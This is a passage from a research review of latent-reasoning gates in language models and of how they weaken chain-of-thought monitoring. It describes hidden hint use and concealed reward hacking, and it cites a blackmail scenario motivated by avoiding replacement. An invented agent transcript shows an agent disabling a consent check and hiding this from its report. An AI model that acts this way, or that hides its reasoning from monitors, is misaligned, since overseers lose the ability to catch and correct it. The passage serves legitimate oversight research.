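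The rule came from a comparison of right and wrong answers. *ThinkRouter* tests Soft Thinking, with every step latent, on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and counts the steps whose top probability falls below a cutoff. In most cases, the chains ending in a wrong answer had a *smaller* share of low-confidence steps than those ending in a right one, especially for cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.9. The paper suggests that blending several weak, incompatible alternatives adds noise, which builds up until the model is confident in a direction with little support.

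Repetition, a known problem with Soft Thinking, could explain part of the pattern more simply, since repeated text is easy to predict. On GPQA Diamond, 20.4% of Qwen3-8B's Soft Thinking chains ended only because Cold Stop cut them off after 256 consecutive steps with entropy below 0.01 nats, compared with 1.2% with ThinkRouter. Wrong chains were also generally longer, and the count pools all steps, so a few long loops could have a large effect on it.

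The pattern complicates oversight, whatever its cause, because a gate that goes latent when the model is confident would write out a smaller share of the reasoning in chains that go wrong. Those are the chains a reader most needs to see. With ThinkRouter running, however, the shares in right and wrong chains moved closer together.

The table gives average accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

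| Model | Written, sampled | Written, greedy | Always latent | Random gate | ThinkRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 41.8 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.9 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 83.9 |

(ThinkRouter's figure for Qwen3-32B is the mean of its three published scores. The paper prints 86.6.)

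The random gate flips a fair coin at each step, and it achieved 55% to 71% of ThinkRouter's gain over sampled written reasoning. That leaves 3 to 9 points for the confidence signal, but the two gates differ in how many steps they make latent as well as in which ones. When Fu and Luo measured Qwen3-8B's entropy, at least 74% of its steps had entropy so low that the leading token must have had a probability of roughly 0.94 or more. ThinkRouter would therefore make at least about three-quarters of the steps latent at any threshold it uses, whereas the coin makes about half of them latent.

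The developers picked each threshold from six values, using ten questions per model and benchmark, and left those questions out of the scores. This is better than tuning on the scored questions, but ten questions are very few. For Qwen3-1.7B they chose 0.4 on AIME 2024 and 0.9 on AIME 2025, two editions of the same contest. Setting aside ten questions also leaves only 20 to score in each edition, so one answer in one of the three runs moves a score by 1.7 points.

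It is also unclear whether the blends contribute anything. If the model mostly follows the top token, as Wu and colleagues found, ThinkRouter behaves much like a sampling rule that takes the top token when its probability passes the threshold and samples otherwise. Greedy decoding, which has no latent steps, gained 7.2 points on Qwen3-8B. Running the sampling rule in ordinary tokens would be a useful control. ThinkRouter, the random gate and Soft Thinking also all used Cold Stop, while the written baselines did not.

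On coding tests the average gain was only 1.0 to 2.3 points, and the random gate did slightly better than ThinkRouter on Qwen3-32B. ThinkRouter's outputs were 6% to 16% shorter than sampled written reasoning on mathematics and science, and 2% to 8% shorter on code. The developers attribute the shorter outputs to the end-of-thinking marker, which tends to appear when confidence is low or has just dropped. Keeping more low-confidence steps may make the marker appear sooner.

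The written steps include words that change direction ("but", "alternatively") or start an operation ("verify", "calculate"), as well as mathematical symbols and units. At latent steps, the program still identifies the top token to check for the end marker, so it could print that token too.

### Selective Latent Thinking: compressing what a small decoder can predict

ThinkRouter swaps one token for one vector, so it saves steps only if the chain happens to end sooner. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, replace up to five tokens with a single vector. They add two small modules to the language model: a one-layer decoder that drafts upcoming text, and a compressor that turns text into a vector. Reasoning then proceeds like this:

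1. The language model supplies the next token, and the decoder drafts up to four more from the model's hidden state.
2. For each drafted position j, the gate computes a score c(j) = w · h(j) + b, where h(j) is the decoder's hidden state and w and b are learned.
3. The gate accepts the longest run from the start of the draft in which every score exceeds a threshold.
4. The compressor encodes the accepted run as one vector, which becomes the model's next input. If the gate accepts nothing, the model writes an ordinary token.

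Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.4, −0.3 and 1.8, and the threshold is 0. The gate accepts the first two positions and stops at the third. It doesn't accept the fourth, despite its high score, because a draft that has gone wrong at the third position is unreliable after that.

In training, a position counts as acceptable if the decoder and the language model each rank the other's top token among their three most likely. Like the confidence scores in CALM, this measures agreement with a larger model rather than correctness. The gate is also applied to the draft before compression, so it doesn't check whether the vector preserved the content. Training has to make that likely, so the compressor learns from worked solutions in which vectors replace some spans and the model has to predict the text that follows each vector.

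A final round of reinforcement learning adjusts all the parts together. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − 0.01 × (number of written tokens) for a correct one. A correct answer with 30 written tokens therefore gets 0.70, and one with 60 gets 0.40.

### Why the numbers stay in words

A single vector can replace a predictable phrase, but it often loses an exact value. Xie and colleagues tested this by applying the compressor without the gate to Qwen3-4B's reasoning. GSM-Hard consists of grade-school word problems with large numbers.

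| What the compressor replaced | Text kept on GSM-Hard | GSM-Hard accuracy (%) | SVAMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 54.7 | 85.5 |
| Random spans of 2 to 5 tokens | about 30% | 17.3 | 78.0 |
| Everything except numbers | about 80% | 51.8 | 84.6 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of spans is decisive. But keeping the numbers also meant compressing far less text, so this experiment can't separate the effect of which spans the compressor replaced from the effect of how many it replaced.

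Numbers stay as text because the small decoder can't predict them well; the gate has no rule about them. In the published examples, the compressor absorbs phrases such as "She needs" and "20 *", and the gate halts just before a result such as 300. Before reinforcement learning, removing the gate and accepting every draft cut accuracy on GSM-Hard from 29.7% to 1.7%. Longer spans also lose information. In a version trained on solutions written as equations, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 45.0% with a maximum of four tokens per vector to 33.5% with seven.

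The next table shows averages over four tests of grade-school arithmetic. CoLaR-2 compresses the whole chain uniformly, and TokenSkip drops less important tokens but leaves the rest as readable text.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no reasoning | 27.7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, full written reasoning | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoLaR-2 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
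| Llama-3.2-1B, Selective Latent Thinking | 54.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 54.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, full written reasoning | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, CoLaR-2 | 50.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, TokenSkip | 73.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Selective Latent Thinking | 72.7 | 33.2 |

The main result, 58% less text for a loss of 2.8 points, holds only for the smaller model. The larger one, Qwen3-4B, lost 6.4 points on average and 15 on GSM-Hard. The lengths for Selective Latent Thinking count only written tokens, which is the right measure for a monitor but understates the computation. CoLaR-2 is a weak baseline, since Qwen3-4B did worse with it than with no reasoning. TokenSkip is a more informative comparison. It reached about the same accuracy with seven more tokens and no latent steps, so a developer could get most of the saving and keep all the remaining reasoning readable.

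The method may suit some other tasks better than arithmetic. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, it cut the text Llama-3.2-1B wrote by 62% and left its score unchanged at 34.8%.

### A matched test of placement

Xie and colleagues also added a learned gate to an existing latent-reasoning model. At each step, the gate selects between writing one token and taking a latent step that covers two or three tokens. To train the gate, they tried all three options at each point in 20,000 solutions the model had never seen, and measured how well the model then predicted the true continuation. They labeled each point with the option that had the lowest error after adding a penalty for writing. The solutions had to be unseen because the model reproduced familiar ones from memory whichever option it took.

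On GSM8K, the model scored 52.7% in 23.8 steps when it wrote everything. The learned gate scored 50.6% in 11.9 steps, while random choice in the proportions used for training scored 35.2% in 14.3 steps. This is much better evidence that placement matters than ThinkRouter's coin flip, because the learned gate scored 15 points higher than random choice with fewer steps. The result may not carry over to soft embeddings, since a latent step that replaces three tokens can do more damage than a blend that replaces one.

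In later reinforcement learning, a reward for correct answers alone did little to favour latent steps, and the gate ended up writing at 83.1% of positions. When Xie and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the latent share fell below 73%, the gate wrote at 33.2% of positions. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77.3% without the penalty and 77.1% with it. How much such a model writes therefore depends largely on what its developer rewards.

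In the main version of Selective Latent Thinking, the drafted words exist as text before the compressor encodes them, so an operator could log them. These drafts may become less reliable after reinforcement learning, which rewards the final answer and brevity but does nothing to keep them accurate.

### LaTER: one latent phase, then a written solution

LaTER switches only once, from a latent phase to a written chain of thought that works through and checks the solution. During the latent phase, a fixed matrix converts each hidden state into the form of an input vector. The matrix comes from the model's own input and output layers, so this version needs no training. The written phase can attend to everything the latent phase computed.

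At every latent step the program decodes the hidden state into a next-token distribution, purely as a measurement. Two signals end the phase:

- The entropy of that distribution exceeds 7 nats, which is as spread out as an even split among about 1,100 tokens.
- The most likely token is one that would end the thinking or the text.

*LaTER* gives a reason for each. Entropy tended to rise during the latent phase, which the developers interpret as a widening search. After some steps, stop tokens often became the most likely next tokens, as though the model had reached a natural end.

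On Qwen3-14B, the untrained version raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 73.3%, a difference of one question out of 30. It also cut the average length from 15,730 steps to 10,661, including latent steps. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 97.2% on MATH-500 but fell by about two points on GPQA and on MBPP+, a coding test. Results were less favourable on other models. For example, OLMo3-32B dropped from 97.6% to 93.6% on MATH-500.

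The developers also trained a version on 69,745 examples. For each problem, a stronger model wrote a short outline of the solution and a condensed derivation. The number of latent steps was about half the number of tokens in the outline, 41 on average. The developers trained a control model on the same derivations with no latent phase.

| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 (%) | Steps | GPQA (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
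| Original model | 70.0 | 15,730 | 62.6 | 6,301 |
| Trained without a latent phase | 73.3 | 12,687 | 61.1 | 5,885 |
| Trained LaTER | 80.0 | 10,575 | 63.1 | 3,885 |

If the trained model keeps to about 41 latent steps, they make up only 0.4% of an average AIME chain, yet the chain is about 2,100 steps shorter than the control's. Either those few vectors replace a great deal of text, or they make the model write more tersely. The difference matters a lot for a monitor, but we can't tell from this comparison which is happening. Replacing the latent phase with meaningless vectors would help distinguish the two.

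Entropy can fail to signal an error, as it did on an AIME problem about counting the ways to fill three rows of a Sudoku grid. Entropy never rose above 1.6 nats in the latent phase, which ended with a stop token. The written solution then treated the third block as fixed once the first two were filled, dropped a factor of 6³, and answered 66 instead of 81. The original model answered correctly. A reader can still find the false assumption in the written solution.

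### A switch token trained by reinforcement learning

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* introduces Switch, in which the gate is part of the vocabulary. The model writes a special token to enter latent mode and another to leave it, with hidden-state feedback in between. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B in three stages:

1. They marked the high-entropy stretches of worked solutions with the two switch tokens, and the model learned to write the marks.
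2. They gradually replaced the text between the marks with latent steps, in all the stretches at once.
3. They applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, for properly paired switch tokens, and for correct answers that used latent mode.

The third stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to a reward more probable. A latent step involves no choice among tokens, so it has no probability to adjust. The switch tokens solve this problem because they have probabilities, so training can change when the model enters latent mode, though it affects what happens in that mode only indirectly.

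Switch scored 79.3% on MATH-500 and 89.2% on GSM8K. The same model trained on ordinary written solutions scored 80.6% and 88.6%, and wrote about 21% more text on MATH-500. The paper emphasises a 25.7-point lead over the best Coconut-style method, but those methods wrote about ten tokens per problem and Switch wrote 1,721. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen3-8B scored 96.0% on MATH-500 with much longer chains. In correct solutions that used latent mode, Switch took only about 7 latent steps alongside 1,197 written tokens.

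The training was also unstable. In the run the developers analysed in detail, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.6% after 800 updates. After about 1,200 updates, the model began entering latent mode on every problem, eventually about 13 times per problem, while its average reward gradually fell.

### Three findings about the latent steps

**The model learns to switch at precise positions.** At the marked positions, the model gave the entry token a probability of 0.85 before reinforcement learning and 0.48 after. The probability was 0.003 or less at random other positions, and about two in a million one token past a mark. A linear probe on the last layer predicted whether the entry token came next with 92% accuracy before reinforcement learning and 88% after. A probe on a layer 24 places from the end did little better than chance.

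**The latent steps affect the answer.** The developers reran the problems that the model had solved using latent mode. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when zeros replaced the vector that the model feeds back, to 90.5% when a random vector of the same length replaced it, and to 81.0% when the model skipped latent mode. The paper concludes that the answer depends on the specific hidden state.

The results with random vectors suggest that the content of the hidden state is not essential, because if it were, random numbers should do about as much harm as zeros. The zeros may have disrupted the model simply because an all-zero input is unlike anything in its training. The sample also seems small, since the three percentages match 7, 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21. The developers selected problems that the model had already got right, so any disturbance could only lower the score. On the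 unselected test problems, the model scored 72% with random vectors and 70% with latent mode skipped, close to the 72.6% reported for that run.

**Most of the useful computation seems to happen at the first latent step.** When the developers decoded the hidden states, the exit token was the most likely one at every latent step, with a probability of at least 0.99 whether the answer was right or wrong. The other candidates related to the problem only at the first step, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry question. The model would exit after one step if the program did not force it to take four. Accuracy was 70.0% with that minimum and 53.0% without it, which suggests that the later steps help, but the two figures come from different stages of training, so they don't settle the question.

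### Other learned gates

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents VITAL, which chooses the tokens to write by how much they matter to meaning, not by the model's confidence. An outside model scores every token of a worked solution. The top 20% in each reasoning step stay as text, and one latent step replaces each run of other tokens. A small network learns to reproduce these choices from the hidden state, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that are correct and short. In relative terms, VITAL's average accuracy was 9.6% higher than that of fully latent methods on GPT-2 and 5.1% higher on Llama-3.2-1B. Keeping important tokens worked better than keeping random ones.

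*TARPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a gate without labels. The gate is a single linear layer that takes the hidden state as input and outputs the probability of writing a token or passing on a soft embedding. Reinforcement learning on the final answer trains the gate and the model together. The trained Qwen2.5 models gained 5 to 11 points on five mathematics tests. The same reinforcement learning with written tokens alone came within 0.4 to 0.6 points of those gains, so the gate contributed very little.

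*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) extends learned switching to agents that use tools over several turns. It maps each latent vector to the nearest token so that the stretches of latent reasoning can be inspected.

### The gates compared

| Gate | Signal | When the model writes | Latent step | Training | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiReasoning | Entropy relative to the last switch | Confidence has risen | Soft embedding | None | Moves with each switch; developers set the waiting window |
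| LEAD | Same as SwiReasoning | Confidence has risen | Soft embedding with an image anchor | None | Same as SwiReasoning |
| SeLaR | Entropy of the top three tokens | Confident | Soft embedding pushed away from the top token | None | Developers, per benchmark |
| DyLaR | Entropy of all tokens | Nearly certain | Soft embedding with residual terms | None | Developers, one fixed value |
| ThinkRouter | Top probability | Unsure | Soft embedding | None | Search on ten questions per model and benchmark |
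| Selective Latent Thinking | Learned score for a drafted span | Draft is unreliable | One vector for up to five tokens | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Developers; adjustable in use |
| LaTER | Entropy or a stop token | After the latent phase | Converted hidden state | Optional, supervised | Developers; the trained version learns when to stop |
| Switch | Probability of the switch token | Outside learned high-entropy stretches | Hidden-state feedback | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | No threshold; developers set a minimum stay |
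| VITAL | Learned importance | Next token is important | Hidden-state feedback | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Developers |
| TARPO | Learned router | Router favours a token | Soft embedding | Reinforcement learning | No threshold; learned |

### Why opposite rules can both report gains

Selective Latent Thinking shortens reasoning but loses accuracy, so its success doesn't contradict SwiReasoning's claim that latent steps at uncertain points improve accuracy. ThinkRouter does conflict with SwiReasoning, because both claim better accuracy from ordinary soft embeddings.

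Blends can do little harm at confident steps, because there they are nearly the same as the top token. At uncertain steps, plain blends have mostly done poorly in tests. SeLaR without its push lost 4 points. While developing TARPO, Zhang and colleagues tried a gate that switches to latent reasoning whenever entropy exceeds 0.5. It lost 3.5 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.3 on the 7-billion one, and tied on the 3-billion one. These results support ThinkRouter's explanation. SwiReasoning may avoid this harm because its 512-step waiting window keeps nearly all of the chain in words.

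Both rules also come with other changes that can raise scores. SwiReasoning forces some chains to end, ThinkRouter uses Cold Stop, and both sample their written tokens, which restores randomness. ThinkRouter's random gate benefits from Cold Stop and sampling, and it achieves more than half of the gain without using confidence. A gate could therefore beat both constant settings even if its confidence rule were the reverse of the right one.

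A direct test would use one model, one kind of latent vector, and the same stopping rules, and reverse only the direction of the gate. It would also have to keep the number of latent steps equal, because most steps are confident and reversing the gate alone would turn a mostly written chain into a mostly latent one.

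## What the written record loses

A monitor can't read latent steps, but ordinary reasoning models also leave things out of their written reasoning. The loss caused by a gate is therefore only the additional information that goes unwritten. How much is lost depends on which steps become latent, and so on whether the gate switches the model to latent reasoning when its confidence is low or when it is high.

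### What ordinary reasoning already leaves out

Cutting a chain of thought short, as early-exit research does, also shows when the answer forms. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this at regular intervals with three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also checked whether the text up to the cut already contained the correct answer. Their latent reasoning score is

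∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr,

where r is the fraction of the reasoning kept (from 0 to 1), a(r) is the accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of those correct answers that the text had already stated. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from half of its reasoning, and the text had already stated the answer in a quarter of those cases. That cut contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 on grade-school problems in English but only 0.03 on AIME problems. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 and 0.06. So the models often reach an answer before they write it when the problem is easy, but rarely when it is hard.

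Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Without any written reasoning, accuracy on the easy problems was only around 20% in English, and it rose steadily as the models kept more of their text. A model that can answer after 40% of its reasoning may well have needed that 40%, even though it didn't need the rest.

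After a model settles on an answer, the text that follows can make the question seem more open than it is. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and found that confidence usually jumps at a single sentence. Gemma 4 26B settled after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often hedged or rechecked the result but hardly changed it. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison is a little uneven because the test with earlier numbers altered also removed the later text, where the model might have caught the errors. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found the same mismatch in nine other open-weight models.

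Models also leave out reasons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the figure for the same model at 74.8%, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate depends a lot on the set-up, but even in the second study the model didn't acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that hints influenced.

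How hard a hint is to use also affects how often models follow it without saying so. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on science questions that each model could normally answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in data surrounding the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. Simple hints raised the rate at which models silently gave the hinted answer by 3 (gpt-oss-120b) to 38 (GPT-5.5) percentage points over the no-hint baseline. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's increase was 5 points, and most models were close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but nearly always disclosed doing so.

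Dhoot and colleagues also found that models mostly disclosed hints that they could have worked out without writing anything. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and complex hint type. The researchers suspect that training has entrenched a habit of thinking aloud.

A gate can remove only the disclosures that a model would otherwise write, whether because it needs the text for a calculation or out of habit. If a model already follows simple hints without mentioning them, the monitor loses no information when that step is latent.

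### Two directions, two blind spots

A gate that switches to latent reasoning when the model is unsure hides choices between alternatives. Suppose an agent is about to write how it will respond to a failed security check, and gives "report" a probability of 0.4, "retry" 0.35 and "bypass" 0.25. In an ordinary chain, the model would pick one word and might then discuss the others. A latent step blends all three. If the next written words describe a retry, the monitor cannot detect that bypassing the check was also a possibility.

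If a gate switches to latent reasoning when the model is confident, the written record loses the steps the model is most confident about. Most of these are harmless, such as the end of a common phrase or the next line of routine algebra. But a model can also be confident about doing something wrong. If it gives "bypass" a probability of 0.98, the gate leaves that step out of the written reasoning because it is so predictable.

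A step can be predictable for the model but surprising to a reader. If the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "bypass" and 0.02 to "report", its entropy is about 0.1 nats. For a monitor that gave "bypass" a probability of only 0.01, the word's surprise would be −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. An overseer needs to know how informative a token would be to a reader, but a gate has no access to that because entropy measures only the model's uncertainty about its own next token.

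The same problem affects Selective Latent Thinking. Its decoder works from the model's hidden state, so it can easily predict a phrase that someone who has only the text would not expect.

There is some evidence that models settle on actions before they discuss them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on hidden states to predict whether a model would call a tool. It sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. This suggests that a model can make an early decision that its written reasoning never presents as one. The experiment covered only ordinary decisions about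 tools, so it doesn't show that harmful intentions form in the same way.

### Which words steer a solution

The argument so far depends on low confidence marking real choices. Research on token entropy partly supports this. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats. The tokens with the highest entropy were typically words like "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect one part of the reasoning to the next. Those with the lowest were typically word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions.

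The researchers call the uncertain tokens forking tokens, because choosing a different token there can change the course of the reasoning. To test this, they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Reducing randomness at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than reducing it elsewhere. When they applied reinforcement learning only to the most uncertain 20% of tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than when trained on all tokens. Training only on the other 80% made performance markedly worse.

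But most uncertain tokens aren't strategic choices. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", by finding wording that recurs across many solutions. More than half of the planning tokens were among the most uncertain 30% of all tokens, but fewer than 10% of those uncertain tokens were planning tokens. The rest often reflected different ways to phrase a sentence or carry out a calculation.

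By these figures, a chain of 1,000 tokens has fewer than 30 planning tokens among its 300 most uncertain tokens, and fewer than 30 among the other 700. A gate that switched to latent reasoning at those 300 would hide most of the planning words, along with at least 270 others. A gate that wrote only at those 300 would keep most of the planning words but lose much of what they refer to. A monitor might then read "suppose", "however" and "so" and learn that the model had changed course, but not what it had supposed or why it changed.

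Written hedges could also be misleading. Scalena and colleagues found that many appear after the answer has settled. Words like "wait" also tend to have high entropy, so a gate that has the model write out its reasoning when it is unsure of the next word would probably preserve some of this idle rechecking while hiding steps that mattered more.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured importance by sentence instead of by token. For a given sentence, they had a 14-billion-parameter model finish its reasoning 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers, keeping only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact.

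Bogdan and colleagues got a different result from a cruder test. They interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, and calculations shifted the answer most. The two results are compatible, because a calculation supplies the answer but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. The study used only ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model solved them some of the time, so the ranking may not hold for agents.

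Even a perfect measure of what steers the model would not be enough for a gate to identify what an overseer needs to read. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), studied four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Some chains contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing the content of these sentences had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, whereas removing plans had a larger effect. Yet a monitor looks for sentences like the one about survival because they are evidence of what the model may do, whether or not they cause it.

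It's also unclear which kind of gate would hide more of the reasoning in chains that go wrong. *HTPO* (2026) reports that the uncertain tokens in wrong answers are more uncertain than those in right ones, which suggests that a gate that switches to latent reasoning when confidence is low would do so more often in wrong chains. ThinkRouter's analysis of Soft Thinking found a smaller share of low-confidence steps in wrong chains, which suggests the opposite. The two results could both be right, because the first is about how uncertain the uncertain tokens are in written reasoning, while the second is about how common low-confidence steps are in latent reasoning.

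### One transcript under both gates

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to import 5,000 customer records. The import stops because some customers have not signed a consent form, and company rules forbid importing their data. For simplicity, the gate chooses once per thought instead of once per token, and "hidden" means the thought is latent.

| Step | What the agent thinks or does | Confidence | Latent when unsure | Latent when confident |
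|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinks: the import stopped at record 412 | High | Written | Hidden |
| 2 | Thinks: these customers haven't signed the form | High | Written | Hidden |
| 3 | Thinks: I could ask for the forms, leave these records out or switch off the check | Low | Hidden | Written |
| 4 | Thinks: asking could take days, so I'll switch off the check | Low | Hidden | Written |
| 5 | Switches off the consent check | – | Visible | Visible |
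| 6 | Runs the import again | – | Visible | Visible |
| 7 | Thinks: an auditor would notice that the check is off | High | Written | Hidden |
| 8 | Thinks: I'll switch it back on and leave this out of my report | High | Written | Hidden |
| 9 | Switches the check back on | – | Visible | Visible |
| 10 | Reports that all the records are in | – | Visible | Visible |

With the gate that goes latent when unsure, the monitor misses that the agent considered and rejected two acceptable options, but it sees steps 7 and 8, which make the cover-up plain. With the opposite gate, the monitor sees the agent choose to switch off the check but not its plan to conceal this, so step 9 looks like tidying up and step 10 like an ordinary summary.

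Now suppose the agent has no doubts and replaces steps 3 and 4 with one confident thought, "I'll switch off the check so that everything goes through." With the first gate, the agent writes out all of its reasoning, including the bad intention, but with the second it writes none, so the monitor sees only four actions. If the most dangerous plans are ones a model has already settled on, the gate that goes latent when the model is confident is worse for oversight.

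Gating whole thoughts exaggerates how much the first gate hides, because real gates mostly work token by token and a hesitant sentence contains many predictable words. In step 4, the gate might blend only "asking" and "so" and still write "I'll switch off the check". By the Qwen3-8B figures, a fixed threshold of 0.672 nats would make about 20% of tokens latent if the gate selects tokens above it, and 80% if it selects those below. DyLaR's much lower threshold of 0.1 nats would make between 20% and 49% latent. These figures are rough because latent steps can change the entropy of later steps.

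### What the monitor still has

The stretches of latent reasoning may be short. SwiReasoning's most extreme chain had hardly any latent steps, and Selective Latent Thinking replaces only a few tokens at a time. A reader can often fill such gaps, but one missing word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "I will not delete the backups" loses its "not". Selective Latent Thinking can also compress many short runs in succession, adding up to more than half the text.

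Later text may also restate what the latent steps produced. If the model infers in a latent step that a server is offline and then writes "since the server is offline", the monitor loses little information. The false assumption in LaTER's Sudoku solution, for instance, appeared in the text. But results are more likely to reappear than reasons, because the model needs a result for its next step but can usually continue without explaining why it rejected an alternative.

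An influence may also be spread across the reasoning, so that there is no single step for the text to restate. Macar and colleagues took a model's reasoning on 40 questions where a hint had changed its answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from each question and gave the same model increasingly long portions of that reasoning. The hinted answer became gradually more likely as the portions grew. Across their full set of chains, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. A monitor would have to notice doubts that the model did not express, and a gate that makes some doubtful steps latent would make that harder.

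Finally, the agent's actions stay visible. A command has to be in text for a computer to run it, and in the transcript above, an alert monitor could catch the violation at step 5 under either gate. For agents, this is the strongest of the three safeguards, although Guan and colleagues' monitors did much worse when they couldn't see the reasoning. It helps less when the harm is in the advice a model gives. If a model changes a diagnosis to agree with the patient, the only action is the diagnosis, which may look reasonable.

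### What a reward for brevity could teach a gate

All of this takes the gate as fixed, but a learned gate can change what it hides as training proceeds. Selective Latent Thinking's reward for a correct answer is 1 − 0.01 × (number of written tokens). Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose four attempts are all correct and use 30, 40, 50 and 60 written tokens:

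| Written tokens | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 40 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 60 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

All four attempts would score 1 if the reward measured only correctness, so training would not favour any of them over the others. Adding the length term makes training favour the shortest attempt, regardless of what the longer ones contain.

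An ordinary model can also shorten its reasoning, but its answers get worse if it drops a sentence that its later steps depend on. A gated model can drop the words and keep their content in a vector. The reward therefore protects only text that the model needs *as text*, such as the exact numbers that Selective Latent Thinking tends to leave in words. Remarks that help the reader but not the model can disappear even if nothing rewards concealment. Examples include an acknowledgement of a simple hint, and the sentence about survival in the blackmail scenario, since removing that sentence barely affected the decision.

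Training can change how much a model discloses even when developers don't intend it to. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to OLMo-3 at successive stages of its training. The model followed hints most often after learning from worked examples, but it was also most open about them at that stage. After the next stage, training on preferred responses, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, often by constructing an argument for the hinted answer and presenting it as its own. The study tested one family of models, and Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that others behave the same way.

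Putting training pressure directly on the written reasoning can also make a model disclose less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run of this kind. The model sometimes used reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

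If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor reading the text could still have found most of the hacks, but it would have missed about four times as many as before, and the fall in mentioned hacks would have looked like a slight improvement.

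Google's run is only an analogy, because it was small, was not part of any production model and involved no gate. The model had to learn either to reason about a hack in other words or to leave it unmentioned. A gated model could also make the revealing step latent. For a model like Switch, that would only require a higher probability for the token that opens latent mode.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Developers of gated models could take the same precaution with penalties for misbehaviour, but not with a reward for brevity, because that reward is meant to shorten the written reasoning.

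## How much reasoning can go unwritten

A reward for brevity can remove words from the transcript only if the model can do the same work without them. The architecture partly determines how much work the model can do between one readable output and the next, and researchers have recently found ways to quantify this amount.

### Opaque serial depth

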